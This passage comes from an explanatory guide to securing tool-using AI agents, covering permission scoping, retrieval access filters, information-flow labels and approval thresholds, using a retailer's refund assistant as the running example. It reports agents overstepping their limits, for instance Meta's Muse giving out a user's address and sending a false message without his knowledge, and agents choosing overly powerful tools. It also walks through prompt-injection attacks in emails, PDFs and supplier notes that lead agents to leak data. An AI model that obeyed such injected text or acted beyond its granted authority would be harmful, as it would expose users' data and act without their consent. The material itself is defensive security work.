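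Removing unneeded tools matters because agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that would work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. If the retailer gives the assistant one tool that reads orders and another that can also edit them, the assistant may well use the editing tool to answer a delivery question.

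Limits on arguments control what each remaining tool can do, for example by capping the kettle refund at $48. Limits on records restrict lookups to the signed-in customer's orders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the amount of data returned to the model as a separate level of control. For example, the retailer could return an order's delivery status but hide the card details. Documents need similar limits.

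A separate test environment protects live systems while the team experiments. A developer trying out new instructions can connect the assistant to invented orders and use payment credentials that work only in the provider's test system. A bad instruction then can't lead to real payouts, even if the assistant makes hundreds of refund calls.

Permissions that look harmless individually should still be reviewed together. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository. The agent can connect information across all four and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

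### Expiry and revocation

Time limits reduce the damage when someone steals a token or the company makes a mistake. Suppose a thief copies a general refund token that allows payments of up to $100 each and has ten minutes left. At one refund a second, the retailer could lose $60,000, compared with $48 if the token were restricted to the kettle order.

Microsoft advises keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on its extra permissions, which should expire when the job is finished. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes giving each permission within a token its own expiry time. The retailer's assistant might keep access to an order for the whole conversation but have only two minutes to issue the refund.

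Revocation means withdrawing access before it expires. It can be delayed because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they still accept the token after the retailer has disabled the agent. Other services check the token with its issuer on every call, which slows each call but makes revocation take effect at once. Microsoft recommends rehearsing revocation, including disabling the agent's identity, replacing its credentials and reversing common mistakes.

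Access can also last longer than the token that created it. If Meta had disabled only its support tool, reset links already in attackers' inboxes might still have worked. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* deals with the general problem of an authorised call returning a new resource or account that the original permissions didn't cover. A team planning for revocation should list what each tool can create as well as what it can use.

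### MiniScope: calculating the smallest set of permissions

Zhu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and IBM built MiniScope to identify automatically which permissions a task needs. It uses the scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish.

The software first records which operations each scope allows. If everything in one scope also appears in another, the software places the smaller scope below the larger one. The agent then submits a list of planned operations, and a solver looks for the set of scopes that covers them all with the lowest total weight. A scope's weight is the number of operations it allows.

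Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can select a scope the task doesn't need. Say a task needs operations A and B. One scope allows A and three other operations. Another allows A, B and four others, and no other scope allows B. Choosing separately would select both scopes, whose operation counts add up to 10, although the second scope covers the whole task with 6. This situation is common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorised by more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

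MiniScope then asks the user to approve any permissions they haven't already granted. Each approval can apply once, until the session ends, or permanently. The agent receives a session token but never the user's real credentials. A separate checker compares each call with the granted permissions and attaches the real credentials only if the call passes.

In tests on invented requests for ten real applications, MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took. When language models chose the permission scopes instead, the commercial models matched the answer from MiniScope's solver 70–83% of the time and the open ones 20–34%. The solver also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission to modify and delete emails, although it was described as read-only. These findings date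 from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm permissions for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. That is a lot of interruptions for a personal assistant, and it would be unworkable for the retailer if staff had to handle every confirmation. Because the users were simulated, the result can't show whether real people would make good decisions.

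Which set of permissions is "smallest" also depends on how the designers weigh permissions. If they only count operations, reading a calendar title is treated as being as serious as deleting a calendar. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether there is only one best answer. Two different sets may each be impossible to reduce, and a person may have to decide which is less dangerous.

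MiniScope can't protect against misuse within a scope. Once a user lets an agent send email, it doesn't stop the agent from emailing the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues chose this fairly coarse level of control to avoid overwhelming users with questions.

### Progent: rules on the contents of a call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules cover both a tool's name and the values passed to it. A rule for the retailer could allow a refund only if the order number matches the kettle order and the amount is no more than $48. The system blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an explanation, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

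In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content. The model can propose changes as new information arrives. An automated logic checker compares the old rules with the new ones. If the new rules allow nothing extra, Progent applies them automatically. Any expansion needs approval, so a model misled by instructions injected into an email can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed. In the tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

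Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, now an old model. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, the success rate of injection attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent. These results came from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and expansions on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

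The initial rules accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks on AgentDojo, cutting them to 2.5% without any updates. That is encouraging for the retailer, whose assistant has a few predictable tasks. Its team could write the rules by hand. Handwritten rules reduced successful attacks to zero on ASB. Model-written rules are riskier for unusual tasks. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites research in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't.

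MiniScope and Progent enforce permissions with deterministic code, according to Michael and Roesner. Neither can determine whether a permitted action is a good idea. Progent doesn't stop an attacker from manipulating a shopping agent into choosing one permitted product over another, and it doesn't check what the agent writes to the user. *Trust Is Not a Score* adds that the evidence behind a permitted call may be out of date. If an employee already refunded the kettle this morning, a second $48 refund would still satisfy the rule, so the refund tool also has to check the order's payment history.

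### Keeping credentials out of reach

Teams sometimes tell an agent not to use a powerful credential but leave it where the agent can find it. An assistant that can run commands might find the payment provider's administrator key in a configuration file. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* argues that credentials should be kept out of the agent's context, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have.

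An agent that holds a user's real credential can bypass the software that checks its calls. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep users' credentials away from the agent. Otherwise, a malicious agent could submit a harmless plan to obtain the credentials and then carry out a harmful one.

The retailer should therefore keep the payment key on the refund tool's own server, outside the model's input and any environment where the assistant can read files or run code. The server still has to check the customer, order and amount on every call, because an assistant that can't read the key can still send requests that make the server use it.

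## Limiting what the system can retrieve and where that information can go

The retailer's refund checks compare amounts and order numbers, which code does well. But the assistant also answers from ordinary text, such as the returns policy, staff guides and past support conversations. For these answers, the application has to select a few passages from thousands of documents before the model can write. The retrieval boundary is the rule that sets which sources and documents the application may fetch for a given user and task. A separate rule has to cover where the information can go next, because someone may be allowed to read a document but not to share it.

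Suppose the retailer stores 20,000 documents and now lets support staff as well as customers use the assistant. Customers may read the public help pages and their own records. A support employee may read 4,000 of the documents. The rest include supplier contracts, payroll files and fraud investigations.

### How retrieval works

A typical system works in five steps, and the first three happen before anyone asks a question.

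1. **Ingestion.** A program copies documents from the places where the company keeps them.
2. **Splitting.** The program cuts each document into passages of a few paragraphs, because a whole manual would take up too much of the model's input.
3. **Indexing.** A small model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The program stores the passages and their embeddings in a search index.
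4. **Query.** When a question arrives, the application converts it into an embedding in the same way.
5. **Ranking.** The search software orders the passages by how close they are to the question, and the application puts the top ten, say, into the model's input.

A customer who writes that a kettle "turned up cracked" can get the passage on damaged goods, even if the message and the passage share almost no words.

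Ingestion creates a second copy of the company's documents, and that copy doesn't automatically keep the original permissions. Unless the team limits which documents each user can retrieve, anyone who can search the index can search all 20,000 documents.

### Copying permissions into the index

Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how engineers applied SharePoint permissions to search results for a customer with many highly sensitive files. SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, records who may open each file. The ingestion program retrieves each document's permissions from SharePoint, including those inherited from the folder above, and stores the permitted users and groups in two extra fields beside the text. When someone searches, the application adds a condition to the query so that it returns only passages whose fields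 list that user or one of that user's groups.

The engineers identified people by permanent ID numbers because names and email addresses change. They also limited what the ingestion program, which copies documents, could read. They had SharePoint's administrators grant it access one site at a time instead of taking the common shortcut of letting it read every site in the company.

The identity in the query has to come from the user's sign-in. In the simplest method Microsoft documents for its Azure AI Search service, the application passes the identity as plain text and the service looks for a match, so a bug that passes the wrong ID would return the wrong person's documents. A newer method, which the documentation lists as a preview, makes the service check the user's signed token. This method can also apply sensitivity labels, markings such as "confidential" that companies attach to files.

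### Filtering before and after ranking

The retailer could instead rank all 20,000 documents and then remove the ones the employee is not allowed to read. If the 4,000 documents the employee can read (20%) were scattered at random through the ranking, an average of 2 of the top 10 results would remain. The chance that none remain is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so the model would receive nothing in roughly one search in nine. Filtering before ranking avoids this because all ten results are documents the employee can read.

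Ranking more results before filtering only partly solves the problem. If the application filtered the top 50, an average of 10 would remain, but about 44% of searches would still return fewer than 10. The method works worst for people with narrow access. For someone allowed to read 1% of the documents, filtering the top 10 would leave no results in about 90% of searches.

Real permissions aren't random. Support staff mostly ask about returns and deliveries, and they are allowed to read most of the matching documents, so the later filter would usually remove fewer results than these figures suggest. For a question about redundancies, it could remove more, because confidential plans might fill all ten places and push out the public staff handbook.

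Late filtering is also less secure. Microsoft's engineers list it as a pitfall because the restricted text has already reached the application, where a log or a bug can expose it. Giving the model everything and telling it not to mention restricted passages would be even worse, since that relies on the model following an instruction.

### Where permission filters fail

A filter applies whatever permissions the company has set, including the mistaken ones. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot for help with her goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and tells her that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that the company had seen many real cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't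 have had access. Zenity sells monitoring for agents, so it has an interest in the problem. Microsoft, which has its own interest in selling Copilot, calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce it.

The usual causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Before AI search, many of these documents were protected in practice because finding them meant looking through thousands of files. An assistant removes that protection without changing any permissions. The retailer can either correct the permissions before ingestion or leave doubtful sites out of the index until someone has reviewed them. The second option is faster but makes some useful documents unavailable to the assistant.

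Copied permissions also go out of date. If the retailer's ingestion program runs at 2 a.m. and a manager removes an employee from the fraud team at 9 a.m., the employee can still retrieve fraud files for another 17 hours. Microsoft suggests refreshing sensitive content more often, or starting a new ingestion whenever a permission changes. Its customer accepted a limited delay. As a second safeguard, the retailer could add a late check that asks the original document store whether the employee may still open the ten highest-ranked passages. This is practical because it takes only ten quick lookups per question, rather than checks on 20,000 documents.

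Caches can also expose one customer's information to another. To save time and money, an application may store an answer and reuse it when someone asks the same question again. If it files answers under the question alone, the second customer to ask "Where is my parcel?" could receive the first customer's address. The application should file each answer under both the question and the customer. It can safely share answers across customers only if they draw entirely on public pages.

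Some agents also have memory, saving notes in one session for use in later ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that, without labels on these notes, the system can't distinguish one user's preferences from a group's sensitive working methods. Leaks between sessions then become the default. A filter on the search index doesn't help, because the notes are no longer in the index. The paper proposes labeling everything the agent saves and checking the label whenever the agent retrieves a note.

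### Answers that several people will read

Permission filters normally check only the person asking. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, shows why that isn't enough when someone else will read the answer. Its main example is an email assistant.

Bob, an attacker, emails Alice to suggest a meeting. Hidden text in the email tells the assistant to look up the revenue of Project X in millions and propose that number as the date. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and writes, "Hi Bob, Sure, how about 7th May?" Alice reviews the draft, sees an ordinary date and sends it. The permission filter has worked correctly, since Alice is allowed to read the revenue figure. Her review doesn't catch the leak, and software that scans outgoing text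 for revenue figures probably wouldn't either.

Bhatt and colleagues propose that a document should reach the model only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. When Alice asks for a reply to Bob, the assistant may use only documents that both can read. If Alice copies in Charlie, Charlie's permissions count too. For a shared document, the system has to check the permissions of everyone who can open it. If a document fails the test, the system asks for Alice's explicit consent or, when it sends emails without review, leaves the document out.

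The rule stops this attack no matter how Bob disguises the information, because the model never receives the revenue figure without Alice's consent. Asking for Alice's consent can also alert her to the attack, since she would see no reason to use a revenue report to arrange a meeting.

The drawback is that people often write emails to tell recipients things the recipients can't look up themselves. An outsider like Bob can read almost nothing in Alice's mailbox except his own correspondence with her. The assistant would have to work from that correspondence and public material, or keep asking Alice for permission, which she might start giving without thinking. Bhatt and colleagues argue for the rule in principle but don't measure how often it would interfere with ordinary replies.

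At the retailer, the rule matters most when staff use the assistant to draft replies to customers. If the search used only the employee's permissions, it could draw on an internal guide to spotting refund fraud, and the draft might explain to a customer how to avoid detection. The search should cover only what both the employee and the customer are allowed to read, which means the public help pages and that customer's own records.

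Filters on retrieval also can't control what a model has learned in training. Companies sometimes fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own documents, and the model may then reveal what those documents contain to anyone who uses it. Bhatt and colleagues would let a person use such a model only if they may read every document in its training set. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning applies this rule by choosing a set of documents and a group of people who may all read every one of them. Under this rule, the retailer couldn't fine-tune its customer assistant on past support conversations, because no customer may read all of them.

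### The Copilot Chat fault of early 2026

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, summarised emails labelled "confidential", despite policies that should have prevented it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January. In an advisory, Microsoft blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February.

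Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Microsoft maintained the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That fits John's description, in which the emails came from users' own folders. But the affected companies had also set a rule that Copilot should not process these emails for anyone, and that rule failed even though the limits on who could read them held.

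The second rule is useful because a summary is new text and may not carry the original's label, so a user could paste it somewhere the confidential email itself could never go. The fault affected particular folders, so a test on an inbox would have missed it. If the retailer excludes a type of document from its assistant, it should place a marked test document in every location the assistant can search and confirm that none turns up.

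### Restricting sources for quality

Some documents are safe for everyone to read but poor sources for an answer. Doctors at a hospital may be allowed to read old guidelines, research papers and colleagues' notes, but the hospital might want a clinical assistant to use only the current approved guidelines when it answers questions about doses. The application can enforce this by filtering on each document's type, version and approval date, the same way it filters on permissions.

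The retailer has a similar reason to keep past conversations out of answers about its returns policy. An employee may once have refunded a kettle after 60 days as a favour. If the application retrieves that conversation, the model could offer the same terms to everyone.

Restricting sources means leaving some questions unanswered. Suppose 200 customers a day ask about returns and the current policy covers 170 of their questions. The other 30 customers must wait for staff. Adding past conversations might let the assistant answer all 30, but with 10 of the answers wrong. A shop might accept that if the mistakes cost a few dollars each. A hospital probably shouldn't, although restricting sources may also be a bigger drawback there, because guidelines tend to have the least detail on rare conditions and patients with several illnesses. Before release, a team can estimate how many questions will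 go unanswered by checking a sample of real ones against the approved sources.

The restriction covers only what the application fetches. If the approved guidelines don't mention a drug, the model may still give a dose from its training, in the same confident tone. The application therefore needs a fixed response for when the search finds nothing close enough. It can also require the model to quote its source, then use code to check that the quotation appears there. This check catches invented quotations but doesn't show whether the quoted passage supports the answer.

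Teams can restrict sources for security too. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting, off by default, that lets administrators stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material. This blocks an obvious route for prompt injection, but it also makes the assistant much less useful to anyone who deals with customers or suppliers.

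### When an agent may read something but not send it

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Meta says Muse usually asks for permission, according to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026).

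Muse needed a limit on who could receive Robb's address and when. No attacker was involved, and the buyer had just asked for the address. Limiting what Muse could retrieve wouldn't have helped, because Muse was acting for Robb, who is allowed to know his own address, and the buyer would have needed it eventually to collect the keyboard.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes information-flow control, which restricts what an agent does with data it is allowed to read. This method labels data, tracks the labels as the data moves, and checks them before the data leaves. If the label on Robb's address had allowed only Robb to receive it, Muse would have needed Robb's agreement to send it to the buyer. The label wouldn't have stopped "Yep, I'm here!", which was false but contained no private data.

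### Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel

The risk of data theft is greater when an agent can read private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. The attacker can use that text to instruct the agent to find particular data and send it to them. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a programming agent to find published work on a topic and compare it with a confidential project. One of the PDFs the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a comparison program written by an attacker. The agent installs the program and runs it on the project's design document, and the program sends the document to the attacker's server. Someone approving each command would see a download, an installation and a comparison,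 all of which sound like part of the job. A sandbox that blocked untrusted websites and confidential files would stop the theft, but the agent could no longer do the comparison.

Commercial products have had similar weaknesses. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes by combining prompt injection with crafted web addresses.

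The retailer's customer assistant has all three ingredients, because it reads order records and customers' attachments and sends replies. Its main protection is that the private data belongs to the customer who receives the reply. The staff version lacks this protection if it can search supplier contracts, read incoming email and write to outsiders. The retailer could split the work between two assistants so that the one that reads outside email can't search contracts. But then neither assistant could answer a supplier's emailed question about that supplier's contract, which staff might reasonably want.

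### Labels that restrict the flow

FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers, allows some of these mixed tasks by giving each piece of data two labels (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

When the model combines several pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a supplier contract, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a complaint about that supplier. Only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both:

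$$\{\text{Ana, Ben, Chloe}\} \cap \{\text{Ben, Chloe, Dev}\} = \{\text{Ben, Chloe}\}$$

Anything that draws on untrusted text becomes untrusted. Before each tool call, code can apply two rules. An action with consequences may run only if the decision to take it is based entirely on trusted data. Information may leave the system only if every recipient is on the information's list of permitted readers.

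Applied simply, these rules stop an agent from making a payment or changing a calendar once it has read one outside email, because everything in the conversation is then untrusted. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. That model receives a placeholder, such as "email 1", which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the task needs a summary, a separate model with no tools reads the email and stores its summary under another placeholder. If the planning model needs information from the email to continue, such as whether the email contains a meeting request, the separate model can return just a yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to insert an instruction.

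Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. The tests didn't include the yes-or-no answers. Without the rules, 152 injection attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES with only its placeholders. With the rules, none succeeded against either. The rules also kept a lot of work from being completed, even when nobody was attacking.

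| Tasks | Basic agent without rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged across the four groups, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. Some of the lost tasks are ones the rules are meant to prevent, such as reading a file and making the payment it describes. In others, GPT-4o mixed up the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 points to 16. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still can't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

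The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real company has to work out in advance where attacks might come from. The rules also don't prevent all harm. An injected email could make the separate model write an empty summary, and someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may be able to infer part of what it read.

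CaMeL, another design from 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. It turns the user's request into a short program, so a retrieved document can't add a step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system also labels inputs by source and checks each tool call against those labels. Bhatt and colleagues object that Bob's attack would still work, because the plan for drafting a reply already includes a search of Alice's mailbox. They add that an attacker can get around CaMeL's checks by disguising the information. Disguising it shouldn't help against FIDES's reader lists if the lists are correct. However it is worded, the draft proposing 7 May would inherit the revenue report's list, which doesn't include Bob.

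This protection relies on the crude assumption that every input influenced the model's output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that nobody can yet trace exactly which inputs did, so the output has to carry the labels of all of them. After an assistant reads a confidential contract, even "Thanks, we received your parcel" counts as confidential. Systems therefore need controlled exceptions, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds. Declassification allows the release of specified sensitive information, and endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, the retailer might declassify the delivery date in a contract so that the assistant can confirm it to the supplier.

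An agent can also get more done under the rules if it takes them into account when it plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested a planner of this kind called Prudentia, which completed more tasks and relied less on human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same rules but ignored them while planning.

### Following data through files

Agents often save their work to a file and use it later, perhaps in a new session. If the label is stored only in the old conversation, the file looks harmless. FLOWSH, the system that Kim and colleagues built for agents that run commands on a computer, stores the labels with the files. It records which files and websites a command actually reads and holds back any changes the command makes. If the labels allow the changes, FLOWSH releases them; otherwise, it asks the user.

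The researchers compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On office-style tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test where nobody could approve actions, none of the injection attacks succeeded. For a company whose staff face constant approval requests, the reduction in approvals seems worth the lower completion rate.

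*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) focuses on actions that look acceptable until someone checks what led up to them. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a check on that one call finds nothing wrong.

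Their monitor keeps a record of each file's lineage, meaning everything that went into it. If an agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1$ to $z_k$, the new file inherits the lineage of them all:

$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup \dots \cup L(z_k)$$

The rule keeps every sensitive source in the record, but it doesn't assume that the agent copied something from every input. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor compares the lineage with the user's restriction and classes the action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown. Hossain and colleagues also used these records to design an approval prompt, but the monitor can block actions without involving anyone.

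In a test on 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction, the monitor detected 107 violations (89.2%), missed seven and classed six as unknown. On 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and classed two as unknown. It did better on violations visible in the call itself (38 of 40) than on those that depended on earlier steps (69 of 80). Without the lineage links, it caught only 48 of those 80.

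Hossain and colleagues then let the monitor block both violations and unknowns while two small open models worked through simulated tasks. For one model, the number of malicious runs that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 52 of 120 to 6. For the other, it fell from 58 to 7. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. That is a much smaller loss than FIDES's, but the two tests used different tasks and models, and this monitor let some attacks through.

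The results also depend on complete records. When the researchers hid part of the activity from the monitor, it caught only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Because it blocked anything it couldn't classify, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. If the retailer wants to track lineage, every tool that reads, copies or exports data has to report what it did, including tools from outside suppliers. If a spreadsheet connector didn't log its exports, the monitor would either miss leaks or block legitimate work.

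## Setting the threshold at which an action needs approval

Even with access and data limits, the retailer's assistant can still take many actions, such as refunding a customer's own recent order, and some will be mistakes. Having staff check every action would often cost more than the mistakes. The retailer's $100 limit on refunds has so far been a guess, and the team needs a better way to choose it.

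### Four ways to treat an action

| Treatment | What happens | Retailer's example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The action takes effect at once | Looking up the signed-in customer's order |
| Run with an undo period | The action goes ahead without approval, but someone can cancel or reverse it for a set time | Changing an account's email address |
| Ask | The action waits until someone approves it | Refunding more than $100 |
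| Forbid | The assistant can't take the action | Sending money to a new bank account |

An undo period works only if someone is likely to notice the mistake and can still stop the harm. A change to an account's email address can meet both conditions if the application notifies the old address and keeps sending password resets there for 24 hours, during which the owner can cancel the change. This fails if a thief also controls the old inbox or the owner no longer reads it.

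Refunds are a poor fit for a delay. The retailer could hold each payment for an hour, but a customer who is about to receive too much money has little reason to report it. The hold would help only if staff checked the queue. That is much like requiring approval, except that a refund nobody checks goes through after the hour instead of waiting.

Forbidding an action makes sense when its worst outcome is severe and the assistant adds little by taking it. The retailer rarely needs to pay a new bank account, so an employee can make those payments by hand.

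### When a check is worth its cost

If a wrong action runs unchecked, the retailer bears the whole loss. With a check, it bears only the losses the reviewer misses, but it pays for the review and sometimes refuses an action that was fine. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is wrong, $c$ the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and $L$ the loss if a wrong action runs. Let $r$ be the cost of a review and $w$ the average cost of wrong refusals per action reviewed. The expected costs are:

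$$\text{run} = pL \qquad\qquad \text{ask} = p(1-c)L + r + w$$

Asking is cheaper when

$$p \times c \times L > r + w$$

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) credits Horvitz with earlier models of this kind, which compare expected outcomes for single decisions, such as whether software should offer a service.

The retailer's numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 2% of the refunds that the assistant proposes are wrong. A review takes three minutes at $30 an hour, or $1.50, and catches 75% of the wrong ones. Leaving out wrong refusals for the moment, a review is worthwhile when

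$$L > \frac{1.50}{0.02 \times 0.75} = 100$$

This gives a threshold of $100. But reviewers will also refuse some refunds that customers deserve. If they refuse 3% of these and each mistake costs $10 in extra messages and lost goodwill, that raises the average cost of a review by $0.98 \times 0.03 \times 10$, or about 29 cents. The threshold rises to about $120.

The estimates are too rough to distinguish $100 from $120. If staff checked 200 test refunds and found four wrong, the measured error rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. Without wrong refusals, those rates would give thresholds of $400 and $40. The retailer might reasonably start at $100 and recalculate once it has more data.

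The error rate may also depend on the amount. If fraud is concentrated among expensive orders, the team should estimate the rate separately for each price range. Once people learn where the limit is, some will ask for refunds just below it, such as $95. Checking a small random sample of refunds below the limit would help the retailer notice this.

Most of the remaining losses may come from those small refunds. Suppose 30 of the 200 daily refunds exceed $100 and average $180, while the other 170 average $40. Reviewing the large refunds costs $45 a day and prevents $81 of losses. Reviewing the small ones would cost $255 and prevent only $102, so they should stay below the threshold. But the retailer still loses $136 a day on small refunds, compared with $27 on large ones after review, and needs a cheaper way than review to reduce those losses.

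For actions without an amount, the formula gives one answer for the whole category. Suppose 1% of email changes are attempted thefts and each successful theft costs $600. A staff check that catches half of them prevents an average loss of $3 per change, which justifies its $1.50 cost. If an undo period lets owners cancel 60% of the thefts and the wait costs 20 cents per change, it prevents an average loss of $3.60 per change and is the better choice.

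The formula works only if the team can put a price on the loss, which is hard to do sensibly for a customer's leaked medical details. Because it uses averages, it also treats one $10,000 loss the same as a hundred $100 losses, although only the first might put a small shop out of business. If an action could cause a loss that is hard to price or large enough to close the business, the retailer should ask for approval every time or forbid the action. Any legal requirement for human involvement applies whatever the result of the formula.

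### When the reviewer misses most errors

Suppose the reviewer catches only 13.6% of wrong refunds, a rate as low as one experiment on approving agents' actions found. If the reviewer never refuses a correct refund, the threshold rises from $100 to about $550. Refunds of $300 may still need checking, even though they fall below the new threshold.

At an error rate of 2%, a $300 refund carries an expected loss of $6. The better reviewer prevents $4.50 of that for $1.50. The weak reviewer prevents only 82 cents, which is less than the review costs. Dropping that review without replacing it would leave the retailer with the full $6 expected loss, so a weak reviewer is a reason to add another control.

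Code that compares each refund with the delivery record and payment history costs almost nothing to run, so it is worth using for refunds of any amount. The retailer could also show the reviewer better evidence or lower the total that the assistant can pay out without approval.

Adding one control changes the value of the others. If the code check stopped half of the wrong refunds, the error rate among the remaining refunds would fall to about 1%. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors would then be worth the cost only for refunds above $200. The team should recalculate the threshold whenever it adds a control or improves the model.

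### Limits on totals

With a $100 limit, five refunds of $90 each can go through without approval, even though they total $450. A customer might split a claim on purpose, or the assistant might repeat a refund because it never received the payment provider's confirmation. A cumulative cap limits the total amount refunded over a period.

The retailer could set two caps on refunds made without approval. The first would limit each customer to $150 in 30 days, so a second $90 refund in that period would go to staff. The second would limit refunds across all customers to $10,000 a day. The overall cap is needed because someone with 50 accounts could stay under the customer cap on each one. Ordinary refunds below $100 come to about $6,800 a day, so the daily cap leaves some room for busy days. If a fault made the assistant pay out $100 every second, the daily cap would stop it within 100 seconds.

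Dakota, a payments company, deals with the same problem in its rules for agents. Each payee can have a separate budget, so adding a payee would increase the total an agent can spend without anyone approving a larger amount. Dakota therefore requires a ceiling on total spending before anyone can add a payee. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Removing a payee is always allowed.

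Dakota advises that an agent check how much of the budget remains before scheduling a payment. Otherwise, the system may not reject an over-budget payment until the due date, days later, leaving the payee unpaid.

If the retailer's daily cap resets at midnight, someone can use the full allowance just before midnight and again just after. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours avoids this. Two refunds that arrive together can also both pass if the code checks them against the same running total, so it should reserve the money for each refund before sending the payment.

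A cap will sometimes stop honest customers. Someone who returns four $40 items from one order reaches $160, and total returns after a holiday sale could pass $10,000 by noon. In both cases the assistant should ask staff for approval instead of refusing, and a supervisor should be able to raise the daily cap.

### Spending mandates

Customers may also use their own agents to buy from the retailer. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle wants the same model again, but it is out of stock. They tell a shopping agent to buy one when it becomes available, for no more than $60. Because the customer may be asleep when that happens, they need to approve the limits in advance. They can do this with a spending mandate, a signed record of what an agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when.

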